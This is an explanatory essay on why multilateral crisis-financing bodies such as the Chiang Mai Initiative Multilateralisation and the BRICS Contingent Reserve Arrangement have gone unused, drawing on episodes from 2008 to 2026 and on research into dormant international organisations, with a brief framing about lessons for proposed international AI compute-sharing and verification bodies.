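# Why new multilateral financing and coordination bodies often go unused, and what that implies for an international AI body

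## What these bodies are and how a member would use one

A regional financing arrangement is an agreement among a group of countries to lend each other foreign currency in a crisis. East Asia has a large one, the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation (CMIM). It covers ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) plus China (including Hong Kong), Japan and South Korea, a group known as ASEAN+3. They have promised one another up to 240 billion dollars. The CMIM took effect in March 2010. No member has ever borrowed from it, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a policy paper by the arrangement's own research office in Singapore, the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO, 2026).

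People who want governments to cooperate on artificial intelligence have proposed two kinds of new international body. One would share compute, the processing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Members would contribute chips, or money for chips, and others would apply to use them. The other kind would check whether governments and the companies on their territory keep to limits on AI development that the members have agreed. These proposed bodies have no record, so anyone judging whether members would use them must reason from the history of older ones. Financial arrangements are a good starting point for the compute proposal, because a government short of dollars has to ask its neighbours for something scarce, on terms they wrote years earlier, and enough of them have to agree. Arms-control inspectorates are a closer comparison for verification, but there too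 a member has to decide that using the body is worth the trouble it will cause.

### Running out of foreign currency

A country pays for most of its imports and much of its foreign debt in currencies it cannot print, mainly the US dollar. Exporters, foreign investors and foreign banks bring those dollars in. In a balance-of-payments crisis, the inflow drops so far that the country can no longer make its foreign payments, or can make them only by letting its currency collapse.

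The Asian financial crisis of 1997 shaped everything described in this section. According to *Asia and the CMIM in the Evolving International Monetary System* (Kadogawa, Khut and colleagues, 2018), government budgets in the region were largely balanced and inflation was modest, but foreign money had poured into real estate and other unproductive assets. Governments had also pegged their currencies to the dollar, formally or informally, so companies that borrowed in dollars saw little reason to protect themselves against a fall in the exchange rate. When investors lost confidence, they pulled out, and foreign banks stopped renewing their loans. Thailand gave up its peg in July, and the crisis spread because investors grouped its neighbours with it. In Indonesia, the falling rupiah made dollar debts so much harder to repay that many companies went bankrupt, which caused a number of banks to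 fail.

Foreign reserves are a central bank's stock of dollars, other foreign assets and gold, held for this situation. The central bank can sell dollars to importers and debtors who need them, and buy its own currency to slow the fall. A conventional rule of thumb is to hold enough to cover three months of imports. After 1997 the larger Asian economies built up far more. Kadogawa and colleagues put the reserves of Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines at around nine months of imports, while those of Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam were below three months or barely reached it. Reserves are expensive insurance, though, because the country could have put the money to other uses and the holdings lose value if the foreign currency depreciates. Governments also fear seeing them run down in a crisis.

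A country that would rather not spend its reserves, or has too few, can borrow through a currency swap, which is an exchange of one currency for another with a promise to reverse it later. Suppose the Philippines needs a billion dollars. Its central bank gives a partner pesos of the same value, receives the dollars, and agrees to swap back after six months with interest. This is in effect a dollar loan with the pesos as collateral. The collateral is fairly poor, since pesos would lose value in the sort of crisis that stops the borrower from repaying, so the lender relies mostly on the borrower's good faith and policies. A swap line is a standing agreement to make such an exchange on request.

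Almost every country belongs to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). How much a member may borrow depends on its quota, which is roughly its subscription to the Fund. In return, the borrower must accept policy changes, known as conditionality, before or after it receives the money. During the Asian financial crisis in 1997, the IMF's standard prescription was high interest rates and restrained public spending. Indonesia entered an IMF programme that October. Malaysia first tried similar policies on its own, found that they seemed to make the slump worse, and turned to capital controls and a fixed exchange rate. An IMF programme can bring in more than the Fund's own loan, because other lenders often lend too. But many Asian governments came out of the crisis believing that the IMF's terms were heavy-handed and unduly harsh, and they did not want to be seen asking for its help again.

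### Four layers of protection

The global financial safety net, as officials call it, consists of a country's own reserves, bilateral swap lines, regional arrangements and the IMF. AMRO describes these as four lines of defence. They differ in how many others must agree before a government can use them. A government can spend its own reserves without anyone else's consent. A bilateral swap needs one willing partner, so it moves quickly and carries little stigma, but it depends on relations between the two governments. A regional arrangement needs the consent of a group. Its members know the region well, and borrowing from neighbours should be less embarrassing than borrowing from the IMF, but the members have little practice in managing crises and may all be in trouble at once. The IMF has expertise and near-universal membership, but borrowing from it brings conditions and stigma.

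The amount available from each layer also varies widely by country. The figures below, from Kadogawa and colleagues, are in billions of dollars at the end of 2017. The swap line figures include many lines in local currencies, which are of limited help to a country that needs dollars. The IMF column gives the limit for a Stand-By Arrangement, the Fund's ordinary crisis loan.

| Country | Own reserves | Bilateral swap lines | CMIM limit | IMF limit |
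|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 130.2 | 55.6 | 22.8 | 28.8 |
| Thailand | 202.6 | 13.7 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| Vietnam | 43.9 | none | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Laos | 1.3 | none | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Thailand's own reserves were about nine times what it could have drawn from the CMIM. Laos, which had far more reason to want help, could have drawn 300 million dollars.

### How the two arrangements came about

The CMIM grew out of a failed proposal for an Asian Monetary Fund, which Japan's finance ministry made in September 1997. The fund would have had ten members and 100 billion dollars, half of it from Japan. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations + 3*, a case study from a Yale University series on crisis lending, the US Treasury and the IMF rejected it quickly and firmly. They argued that easy regional money would let governments put off painful policy changes, and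 that the fund would duplicate the IMF.

In May 2000, in the Thai city of Chiang Mai, the ASEAN+3 finance ministers agreed to a much more modest plan. They would enlarge an old swap arrangement among the Southeast Asian countries, and China, Japan and South Korea would sign bilateral swaps with those countries and with each other. Members had used the old arrangement, which dated from 1977, five times before its enlargement, but not in 1997 or 1998. One scholar cited by the New Bagehot Project blames its size, which was then only 200 million dollars. The new bilateral network reached 90 billion dollars by April 2009, in sixteen agreements among eight countries, none of which included the smaller Southeast Asian economies. Washington and the IMF accepted this version. It supplemented the Fund, and a borrower needed an IMF programme to draw most of the money.

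Nobody drew on the Chiang Mai swaps during the 2008 global financial crisis, their first real test. South Korea and Singapore got dollar swap lines from the US Federal Reserve instead. Nemoto and Pang (2024) conclude in *Institutionalizing ASEAN+3 Regional Financial Cooperation and the Birth of AMRO* that neither the Chiang Mai swaps nor the IMF's facilities were particularly attractive to the region's authorities, who preferred Federal Reserve dollars that came without conditions. One is a former member of AMRO's staff and the other a current member, and both wrote in a private capacity. Thailand's finance minister called the Chiang Mai arrangement "more symbolic than truly effective".

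The ministers responded by expanding the arrangement. They had been discussing since 2005 how to replace the bilateral deals with a single contract, and the crisis sped up the talks. At a special meeting in Phuket in February 2009, they raised the planned size from 80 to 120 billion dollars and agreed to set up an independent office to monitor members' economies. The contract took effect on 24 March 2010 as the CMIM, and the monitoring office, AMRO, opened the following year. In 2012 the ministers agreed to double the total to 240 billion dollars and add a facility that countries could use when they saw a crisis coming. These changes took effect only in July 2014.

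In the same month, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa signed a treaty in Fortaleza, Brazil, creating the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement (CRA), a set of promises to lend one another up to 100 billion dollars. China promised 41 billion, Brazil, Russia and India 18 billion each, and South Africa 5 billion. The treaty entered into force on 30 July 2015, and after the CRA's governing bodies held their first meetings in Ankara, the Russian central bank announced that it was fully operational. *$100bn BRICS monetary fund now operational*, a news report from the trade-law centre tralac, describes the CRA as an alternative to the IMF's emergency lending, whereas the Chiang Mai ministers had been careful to promise only a supplement.

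### A request, step by step

No one has made a real request to the CMIM, so the procedure exists only in documents and rehearsals. The contract is not public, but AMRO sets out the main rules, and the Philippine central bank's *Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization* (2022) gives much of the detail. The Philippines, for example, has pledged 9.1 billion dollars and may borrow up to two and a half times that, or 22.8 billion. Without an IMF programme, it may draw 40 percent of that limit, or 9.1 billion, the same amount it pledged.

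Any member can request financing from either the Stability Facility, for countries already in difficulty, or the Precautionary Line, for countries that expect to be. It sends the request to the two countries whose turn it is to chair the group that year, one from ASEAN and one from among China, Japan and South Korea. In 2026 the chairs are the Philippines and Japan, so if the Philippines made a request, it would also be one of the two countries receiving it. The chairs forward the request to a committee of deputies from the members' finance ministries and central banks and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, and call a meeting.

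AMRO has an advisory role. It consults each member every year in normal times, and in a crisis it uses that knowledge to prepare a recommendation on the request. It has also helped write guidance for the deputies on what policy conditions to attach. The guidance covers loans both with and without an IMF programme, according to AMRO's *Supporting CMIM Operations and Developments* (2021). Before voting, the deputies must review the country's economic and financial situation, and the country must not be in default under the agreement. A country requesting the Precautionary Line is also assessed in five areas: its external position and market access, fiscal policy, monetary policy, financial sector soundness, and data adequacy. If it passes, it can later draw on its line without another vote.

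The deputies decide by a two-thirds majority, with votes that depend partly on how much each member has pledged. Ministers need consensus only on fundamental matters, such as the CMIM's total size. According to the Philippine central bank, the deputies have two weeks to decide after receiving a request. *The 3rd ASEAN Reader* (2015) puts the typical time at seven days. Both figures are intended timelines that have not yet been tested in a crisis.

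If the vote passes, each central bank makes its own swap with the borrower, in proportion to its pledge. There is no central fund, and each bank keeps its promised dollars in its own reserves until then. Japan, which has pledged $76.8 billion, would supply about a third of a Philippine loan. A member can ask the deputies to excuse it from contributing, and in extraordinary circumstances it can stay out without their permission. This appears to be the "escape" procedure that members first rehearsed in the test run AMRO (2023) describes.

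A swap without an IMF programme lasts six months, and the borrower can renew it three times, for two years in all. With an IMF programme, each swap lasts a year, and the borrower can keep renewing it for as long as the programme continues.

According to the New Bagehot Project, as of about 2023 a borrower would pay the market interest rate for six-month dollar loans, an adjustment of 0.428 percentage points, and a premium that starts at 1.5 points and rises with further renewals to a maximum of 3. On 9.1 billion dollars, the adjustment and starting premium would add roughly 88 million dollars to the market interest over the first six months. The old Southeast Asian arrangement charged a premium of only a quarter of a point. The higher premium dates from the bilateral Chiang Mai swaps, and the political scientist John Ciorciari has explained it as a signal to lenders and Western observers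 that nobody was offering easy money. A borrower today might face somewhat different terms. AMRO (2024) reports that it completed a review of the margins in 2023, and the ASEAN+3 ministers (2026) have agreed to review the dollar margin every three years from 2027.

After receiving the money, the borrower must submit regular reports on its economy and take part in the group's policy discussions. AMRO monitors how the borrower uses the funds and what effect they have.

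A planned third facility, the Rapid Financing Facility, would lend quickly after a sudden external shock, such as a pandemic or a natural disaster. Ministers endorsed it in 2024 and approved the necessary amendment in 2025, but members had still not finished signing as of July 2026, according to AMRO's *Regional Resilience* (2026).

Meanwhile, members have held sixteen test runs since 2013, some jointly with the IMF. In 2024 they tested a request for a mix of dollars and local currency, as AMRO's *Empowering Financial Security* (2025) recounts. In 2025 they rehearsed the Rapid Financing Facility, which they had not yet brought into force. The ministers have announced that the seventeenth test, due later in 2026, will involve actual transfers of money.

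## Telling an unused body from an unneeded one

The CMIM's members have rehearsed a loan sixteen times but have never made a real one. Perhaps no member has run short enough of dollars to need its neighbours, or perhaps some have and went elsewhere for them. The lack of loans fits both explanations, so anyone judging the arrangement needs other evidence, starting with how unusual it is for an international body to go unused.

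### How common inactivity is

It is not unusual for an international body to survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, followed 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. About 52 percent were alive, nearly 38 percent were "zombies" and around 10 percent were dead. A zombie keeps its office open and holds meetings but makes little progress on the job its members gave it.

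Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, started with a standard list of organisations that have more than two members, regular meetings and a secretariat, and kept those that aim for at least a free-trade area. Her sample ranges from the European Union to little-known groups such as GUAM (Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova). Some organisations appear more than once, under successive names.

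For each organisation in each year, Gray checked whether it had met and whether its members traded with one another at least as much as predicted. She took the information on meetings from a reference work, the Yearbook of International Organizations. If the Yearbook omitted an organisation or listed it as inactive, she coded it as dead for that year, regardless of how much its members traded. She predicted trade with a gravity model, a standard formula that estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. She then subtracted predicted trade from actual trade for each pair of members and added up the differences. She coded an organisation that met as alive if the total was zero or more, and as a zombie if it was negative.

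The percentages are shares across years, so any of the 70 organisations can move from one group to another. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, for example, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency. It next met in full in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Gray coded it as a zombie from 1994 and as alive again in 2013.

This is a crude measure, as Gray partly concedes. One meeting a year is a low threshold, and neighbours may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to their membership. An organisation can also fail at trade and do something else well. The Economic Community of West African States did little to liberalise trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and now has what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Gray ran further tests to allow for such shifts in mission, and her results barely changed.

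Gray argues that organisations thrive when they have good staff and their members let those staff get on with the work. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the hardship pay that the US State Department sets for the city where each organisation has its headquarters. It ranges from nothing in Brussels to 25 percent of salary in Jakarta and 50 percent in Freetown. For autonomy, she used another scholar's score, which runs from zero, for no joint institutions, to five, for institutions that make the main decisions themselves. Organisations in cities with higher hardship pay were more often zombies or dead, and those with more autonomous staff were more often alive. In Gray's model, an organisation at the average hardship level of Georgetown, Guyana, where the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has its secretariat, is about equally likely to be alive or a zombie. Consultants complained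 in a report on CARICOM that its young professionals stayed just long enough to improve their CVs.

In the models that tested each outcome separately, hardship cities were associated only with zombie status, and low autonomy only with death. Governments that expect little from an organisation might put it in an out-of-the-way city and give its staff no power, in which case the weak secretariat is a symptom of their low expectations. Gray controls for how similarly the members vote at the United Nations, and argues that governments would hardly rent a building and hire people for something they expected to fail. That argument is reasonable for a trade bloc, but less convincing for a body that ministers set up in the middle of a crisis, when the announcement may benefit them a good deal whatever happens afterwards.

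A more serious difficulty for the CMIM is that an emergency fund, unlike a trade organisation, should not have something to show every year. Gray mentions in a footnote that governments could set up a body to lie dormant until they need it, though she thinks this happens more often in security than in economics. Her example is the Caribbean's Regional Security System, which dates from 1982 and has done little since the 1983 invasion of Grenada except hold occasional military exercises. The CMIM is an economic body of this kind, and it holds test runs instead of military exercises. The 38 percent is therefore not the chance that a new emergency fund will turn out to be a zombie.

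Organisations that have ceased to exist are easier to count. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them ended within a decade of their founding. Members replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58 outright and merged 40 into other organisations. Only 48, or 22 percent, fell into disuse, defined as ten years without a full meeting or other visible activity.

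The measured death rate of international organisations depends heavily on whether an organisation that passes its work to a successor counts as dead. Excluding replacements and mergers lowers the share of deaths in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data from 39 to 21 percent. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, rechecked a similar list of 534 organisations and found 140 deaths, or 26 percent. Ten percent of major organisations, which have many members, strong institutions or a substantial staff, had died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones.

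An earlier paper by the same two scholars, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020), used survival analysis on a sample of 150 organisations to find what keeps them alive. Secretariat size was the only factor that clearly predicted which ones died, and those with large staffs rarely did. Wars between members, economic crises and flexible treaty terms made no detectable difference. One reason may be that officials resist closure and look for new tasks when the old ones run out. If so, survival is poor evidence that members are using an organisation for its original purpose.

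None of these counts would identify the CMIM as a problem. Its ministers meet every year and its research office publishes steadily, so it is far from disused under the ten-year rule.

### A busy office and an idle fund

In August 2026, Gray proposed a finer set of measurements in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026). She advised governments to track an organisation's meetings and outputs and compare both with that organisation's own recent past. A universal benchmark would mislead, she argues, because organisations' mandates and rhythms differ so much. If meetings and outputs both hold up or grow, the organisation is in "life". If meetings continue while outputs shrink, or both stay flat at a low level, it is in "stagnation". New kinds of output, with meetings steady or falling, indicate "change", and a lasting fall in both meetings and outputs is "decline".

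Gray says that the labels describe activity and do not measure whether an organisation is any good. Inactivity may even be "politically useful dormancy", in which members cheaply preserve legal powers, experience and contacts they may want later. Her best example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. It lost its purpose in the 1950s as the aid ran out, and its members kept meeting but achieved less and less. But the meetings gave them somewhere to negotiate a new role, and in 1961 it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which still produces economic data and country reviews.

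Gray also asks reformers to find out what is limiting a body's output. Sometimes members are unwilling to authorise anything, and hiring more staff will not change that. In other cases members want action but the secretariat lacks the people or skills to deliver it, a problem that more summits will not solve.

Gray's framework gives a confusing answer in East Asia, because AMRO and the CMIM behave so differently. AMRO (2026) lists among its work in 2025 support for amendments to the CMIM agreement, progress towards the Rapid Financing Facility, a study of whether members should pay in capital, and a pilot in Cambodia of a new technical assistance programme. An analyst who counted these along with the annual meetings would probably put the whole system under "life", or under "change" because of the new facility. Gray's earlier theory would predict a similar result, because AMRO is in Singapore,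 an attractive posting, and its advisory role would earn a middling score for autonomy.

For financial institutions, however, Gray suggests lending as a possible measure of output. By that measure, the CMIM has produced nothing since it took effect. Comparing a body with its own past works well if it was once active, but the CMIM's lending has always been zero, so it cannot have declined. For a body that has never lent, an analyst has to look at what its members did when they needed money.

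Counting reforms as output can also mislead. Members have enlarged the CMIM, added facilities, rewritten its rules and rehearsed them. This takes skilled work, but it could go on indefinitely without any money reaching a country in trouble.

### The insurance objection

The CMIM's defenders can compare it to fire insurance, which a family can value even after paying for sixteen years without making a claim. The CMIM exists for rare disasters, and it may be undrawn simply because none has struck.

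AMRO makes a version of this argument, saying that the lack of use partly reflects the region's resilience and the availability of other layers of the global financial safety net. It adds that other regions have had the same experience. In 2020 the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, opened a credit line for the pandemic, and no member drew on it. That same year the Latin American Reserve Fund, which is owned by several of the region's governments, created a Covid-19 line with repayment periods of up to five years. The line stayed open until the end of 2021, and nobody used it.

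A stronger form of the argument is that a credit line can work without anyone drawing on it. Investors sell a currency partly because they fear that others will sell first and exhaust the central bank's dollars. If they know that the central bank can get more, they have less reason to sell, and it may never need to borrow. CSIS's *The Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization (CMIM)*, a commentary by Olivia Negus, then a research intern at the Washington think tank, cites the calming effect of Federal Reserve swap lines in 2020 as evidence that the idea behind the CMIM is sound. During the previous crisis, the Federal Reserve opened a line for Singapore in October 2008, and Singapore never drew on it.

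So a count of zero loans proves very little by itself. But some implications of the insurance argument are unfavorable to the CMIM.

If governments valued the CMIM as insurance, we would expect them to apply for coverage when a crisis threatened. The CMIM has offered a Precautionary Line for this purpose since 2014, but no member has applied. Governments elsewhere did want such protection in the first months of the pandemic. CSIS notes that the IMF made more than 45 billion dollars available to Chile, Colombia and Peru through its Flexible Credit Line, a facility for countries with strong policies that may never need to draw on it.

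Colombia and Peru were also members of the Latin American Reserve Fund, whose Covid credit line went unused. In December 2020 Colombia drew about 5.4 billion dollars from its IMF credit line. So at least one of the undrawn pandemic lines that AMRO cites went unused while a member borrowed heavily elsewhere. The European case looks more like a lack of need for that particular loan, since the European Central Bank was buying government bonds heavily at the time and euro-area governments could borrow cheaply in the markets. Both funds had also lent in earlier crises, so investors and governments had seen them pay out, which the CMIM has never done.

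That matters for the calming effect too, because a promise of dollars reassures investors if they believe the country would ask for them and get them. Many central banks had used the Federal Reserve's lines, whereas the CMIM has only had test runs. The CMIM may reassure markets anyway, but its members do not behave as if they were counting on it. Many of them hold far more in reserves than they could borrow from the arrangement, even though reserves are expensive. This evidence is only suggestive, because governments also accumulate reserves for other reasons, such as holding down their exchange rates.

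The size of those reserves also complicates AMRO's appeal to resilience, because part of that resilience consists of dollars that governments saved after 1997 so that they would never have to ask for help again. A country with enough reserves to cover nine months of imports seldom needs its neighbours' help, but it may have saved that much to avoid relying on them.

### A test based on episodes

Answering the insurance objection properly requires listing every episode in which a member had the need the body was built to meet, and recording where the member went for help.

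The CMIM's stated purpose is to help with balance-of-payments problems and short-term shortages of foreign currency. The test of whether a member needed this help can't depend on whether it approached the CMIM, or it would be circular. A government showed the need if it asked anyone for emergency foreign currency, arranged a standby loan in case it ran out, postponed payments to foreign creditors, or lost reserves at an alarming rate. The record should include dates and amounts and list requests, approvals and drawings separately, since a government can ask for 700 million dollars and get half, or be approved for 30 billion and draw none.

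Each episode then falls into one of three categories. The body was *unneeded* if the member managed with its own reserves or the pressure passed before the member had to find money. It was *bypassed* if the member needed help and could have applied to the body, but went to an outside option, meaning another source of the same kind of help. It was *unable to act* if it could not have met the need, for example because it excluded the member or had far too little to lend.

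The table below applies the test to the Chiang Mai arrangements and to the BRICS countries' CRA. Amounts are in US dollars.

| Date | Member | Body available | Where the member went | Amount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | South Korea | Chiang Mai bilateral swaps | Federal Reserve swap line, drawn | up to 30 billion | Bypassed |
| October 2008 | Singapore | Chiang Mai bilateral swaps | Federal Reserve swap line, not drawn | up to 30 billion | Bypassed as insurance; no loan needed |
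| Early 2009, after the 2008 shock | Indonesia | Chiang Mai bilateral swaps | Standby loans from the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, Japan and Australia | 5.5 billion | Bypassed |
| March 2020 | South Korea and Singapore | CMIM | Federal Reserve swap lines | up to 60 billion each | Bypassed |
| June 2020 | Myanmar | CMIM | IMF | about 700 million sought; 356.5 million approved that month | Probably bypassed |
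| July 2020 | South Africa | CRA | IMF | 4.3 billion | Bypassed |
| Since 2022 | Laos | CMIM | Postponed debt payments, largely to China | about 670 million in 2023 alone | Mostly unable to act |
| 2026 energy shock | No member publicly identified | CMIM | No emergency borrowing reported | none reported | Unneeded so far |

South Korea in 2008 is the clearest case. Its banks had borrowed heavily in dollars, foreign lenders were refusing to renew the loans, and the won was falling fast. On 29 October the Federal Reserve announced a swap line of up to 30 billion dollars, and South Korea borrowed more than 16 billion through it. That December, South Korea also arranged larger swaps with the central banks of China and Japan, outside the Chiang Mai network. Its neighbours were evidently willing to help, but neither they nor South Korea used the Chiang Mai arrangement they had built for this purpose,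 under which most of the money was available only with an IMF programme.

Indonesia had no Federal Reserve line, but it still did not draw on the Chiang Mai swaps. Instead it assembled 5.5 billion dollars in standby loans from two development banks and two friendly governments, one of which, Japan, was also a partner in the Chiang Mai network. The loans were meant to support the government's budget if markets closed, so they were not a perfect substitute for a currency swap. Defenders of the CMIM could fairly say that any sensible government would take Federal Reserve dollars first, and that a fallback still has value for countries that cannot get them. But Indonesia was one of those countries, and when it wanted protection in a dollar crisis, it arranged it outside the Chiang Mai network.

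The bilateral network was "unable to act" for the smallest economies in Southeast Asia in 2008 because it did not include them. The older ASEAN swap arrangement was also "unable to act" in 1997 because it was far too small to help Thailand or Indonesia.

### The pandemic and after

By 2020 the CMIM had a single contract, a research office and 240 billion dollars in pledges, so the excuses of 2008 no longer applied. In March the price of dollars rose sharply and capital poured out of emerging markets. The Federal Reserve expanded its swap lines to cover fourteen central banks, including those of three CMIM members, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. South Korea's new line was worth up to 60 billion dollars. The country could have drawn 38.4 billion from the CMIM, according to *Perjanjian Chiang Mai Inisiatif Multilateralisasi Berlaku Mulai Selasa Ini* (2020), an Indonesian-language report from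 the South Korean broadcaster KBS World.

The Federal Reserve also let other central banks borrow dollars against the US government bonds they held. In *Two Decades On, ASEAN's Fragile Safety Net is Untested* (2020), Vasuki Shastry, a former IMF official, described the region's policy as "anything-but-Chiang-Mai" and compared its officials to firefighters who would not roll out the engine for the biggest blaze the neighbourhood had ever seen. He wanted ASEAN to use the Chiang Mai arrangement, so he was not looking for excuses to dismiss it.

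Some CMIM countries, however, were not in serious trouble. CSIS reports that reserves fell between February and March 2020, but by June they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic levels, or exceeded them, in all the CMIM countries for which the IMF had data. A country like Thailand, which had very large reserves that fell for only a few weeks, probably didn't need CMIM's money. The Federal Reserve's rescue of the world's dollar markets also helped such countries indirectly, even though they had no swap line of their own.

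Others may have turned to their neighbours. Yaechan Lee, then a doctoral student at Boston University, says in *Summer in the Field*, a report on interviews with policymakers in Seoul, that countries in the region relied heavily on bilateral swaps during the pandemic. Lee counted almost $170 billion in swap lines between five Southeast Asian countries and China, Japan and South Korea as of 2020. Singapore had $51.8 billion, Indonesia $47.8 billion, Malaysia $41.4 billion, and the Philippines and Thailand about $14 billion each. Lee suggests that the abundance of these lines may explain why members neglect the CMIM.

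The table is good evidence of which swap lines governments had, but much weaker evidence of which ones they used. A line of 15 billion dollars may go unused, just as the CMIM has. Most of the Chinese and South Korean lines were also in local currencies, which can pay for imports from the partner but cannot repay a dollar bond. Classifying a country as "bypassed" because of its swap lines would require evidence that it drew on them, or at least turned to them when it was under pressure, and Lee's count alone does not provide that evidence.

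Myanmar is a better-documented but still ambiguous case of a CMIM member borrowing elsewhere. Shastry reported in June 2020 that it was seeking 700 million dollars from the IMF, which other low-income ASEAN countries were reluctant to approach. The IMF approved 356.5 million dollars that month and a similar amount in January 2021. Shastry describes the purpose as covering budget shortfalls from spending on health, welfare and economic recovery, and a currency swap that falls due after six months is poorly suited to that. But IMF emergency loans require an urgent balance-of-payments need, so "probably bypassed" seems right, although someone who read the CMIM's mandate narrowly could leave Myanmar off the list.

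South Africa's case is less ambiguous. It was a founding member of the CRA, the supposed alternative to the IMF. But when the pandemic hit, it asked the IMF for emergency financing and received 4.3 billion dollars in July 2020, on much lighter terms than an ordinary IMF programme. If South Africa did not turn to the CRA in the worst global recession in decades, it is hard to think of when it would.

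Laos has had the most prolonged trouble of any CMIM member. Its currency fell sharply in 2022, fuel ran short, and it owed foreign creditors far more than it could comfortably pay. It has coped largely by postponing payments, above all to China, its biggest creditor. In 2023 it postponed about $670 million in principal and interest, more than twice the $300 million that the CMIM would lend it at most. The length of CMIM loans is as poor a fit as their size. Laos has a debt problem that will last for years, and a CMIM swap is a short loan that must be repaid in dollars, so taking one would have left Laos with another creditor to repay soon.

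This is why the verdict is mostly, but not entirely, "unable to act". A few hundred million dollars could have bought fuel and medicine in the worst months of 2022, but Laos does not appear to have asked, perhaps because it judged that there was no point. Without a request, we can't tell how the other members would have voted, and nobody knows whether the CMIM would have approved help for any of the countries in the table.

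### How far resilience explains the record

AMRO attributes the CMIM's lack of use to the region's resilience and to members having other sources of help. The first reason would mean the CMIM was unneeded, and the second would mean members bypassed it.

Both are right, but about different parts of the record. The CMIM has had thirteen member countries for sixteen years, or roughly two hundred country-years, and in the great majority of those nobody was visibly looking for emergency dollars. Resilience explains those years, though large reserves are themselves a way to avoid borrowing from neighbours. It does not explain what happened when countries did seek help. In the episodes above, South Korea and Singapore turned to the Federal Reserve, Myanmar and South Africa to the IMF, and Indonesia to development banks and friendly governments, while Laos relied on its creditors' patience. The list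 leaves out milder currency scares, so it cannot show how often members bypass the CMIM. Even so, no member has drawn on the CMIM in sixteen years, and a single case would have greatly strengthened the insurance argument.

The countries in these episodes also differed in wealth. South Korea and Singapore had an outside option that was larger and more attractive than anything the region could offer. Myanmar and Laos did not, and a regional fund ought to matter most to members like them, but they did not use it either. A body that richer members do not need can still be worth having if poorer members can use it.

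The energy shock of 2026 is the latest test, and it is not over. Meeting in Samarkand on 3 May, ASEAN+3 finance ministers and central bank governors warned that the oil shock caused by war in the Middle East would weaken growth and raise prices, with "broader and more persistent" effects if the crisis dragged on, according to BusinessWorld's *ASEAN+3 finance, central bank chiefs vow stronger regional ties amid shocks* (2026). They responded by trying to bring the Rapid Financing Facility into force sooner, as The Nation's *ASEAN+3 speeds up emergency financing tool as global risks rise* reports. A month earlier, AMRO had said in its annual report that the region was better placed to withstand an energy shock than in previous episodes, according to Bernama's *ASEAN+3 Better Positioned To Weather Energy Shocks* (2026). The judgment "unneeded so far" is therefore provisional, and a single loan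 request to the IMF would overturn it.

Until 11 November 2026, a member that needed money quickly could explain not using the CMIM by saying that it had no quick facility. The amended agreement creating one took effect that day, according to The Philippine Star's *ASEAN+3 emergency financing facility takes effect* (2026). Members can now request emergency dollars, renminbi or yen after an external shock without having to qualify in advance. If a member runs short this winter and goes to Washington for money instead, it will have bypassed a facility designed for almost exactly that situation.

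## Terms of access: conditions, the IMF link and stigma

The most familiar explanation for why the CMIM has gone unused is that members dislike the terms of borrowing, above all the rule that a large loan requires an IMF programme. The facility that took effect in November 2026 is a test of this explanation because it sets no policy conditions. The explanation fits some of the episodes well and others badly.

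### Why lenders set conditions

The borrower's currency is poor collateral, and a central bank has few ways to force a foreign government to repay. The lender is therefore best protected if the borrower fixes whatever drained its dollars. Conditions are promises to do that, for example by raising interest rates, cutting the budget deficit or closing insolvent banks. The lender can pay out the loan in instalments and stop if the borrower breaks its promises.

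Lenders also worry that the prospect of a cheap rescue encourages risk-taking, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose that letting banks borrow heavily in dollars adds 2 billion dollars to a country's national income in nine years out of ten, and causes a crisis costing 30 billion in the tenth. The average loss is 1.2 billion a year, so a sensible government restrains the banks. Now suppose the country's neighbours promise a loan that would cut the cost of the crisis to 10 billion. The same policy then yields an average gain of 0.8 billion a year, and the government has reason to let the banks borrow. If the loan comes with conditions that the government dislikes as much as losing another 15 billion, the policy again has a negative average return.

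These numbers are invented, but the US Treasury reasoned in much the same way when it opposed the Asian Monetary Fund in 1997. The argument can be overstated. A currency crisis tends to end the careers of the ministers in charge, so they have a strong reason to avoid one even if rescue loans come on easy terms. Conditions designed for reckless governments also apply to a government that acted responsibly but needs help after an earthquake.

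A lender can set its conditions before or after it lends. The CMIM's Precautionary Line assesses a country's policies in advance, which rewards careful governments and imposes few further conditions once they qualify. But the countries most likely to need money would often fail that assessment. An ordinary IMF programme accepts such countries and requires changes afterwards, and Asian governments remembered those requirements from 1997.

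### Relying on the IMF

According to the New Bagehot Project, the Chiang Mai swaps set up in 2000 had no central body to design and monitor loan conditions, so the East Asian lenders relied on the IMF's conditions to ease their worries about repayment and moral hazard. The lenders could have written their own, but they would have needed staff to do it, and Japan or China would have had to tell a neighbour to cut its budget. Both governments presumably preferred to leave such unpopular demands to the IMF.

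Under the first bilateral swaps, a borrower could draw only 10 percent of the agreed amount without an IMF programme. Southeast Asian governments, the likely borrowers, lobbied for a larger share, and it rose to 20 percent in 2005. The CMIM started with the same share in 2010. Its members raised this share, which they call the de-linked portion, to 30 percent in July 2014 and to 40 percent on 31 March 2021 (AMRO, 2021).

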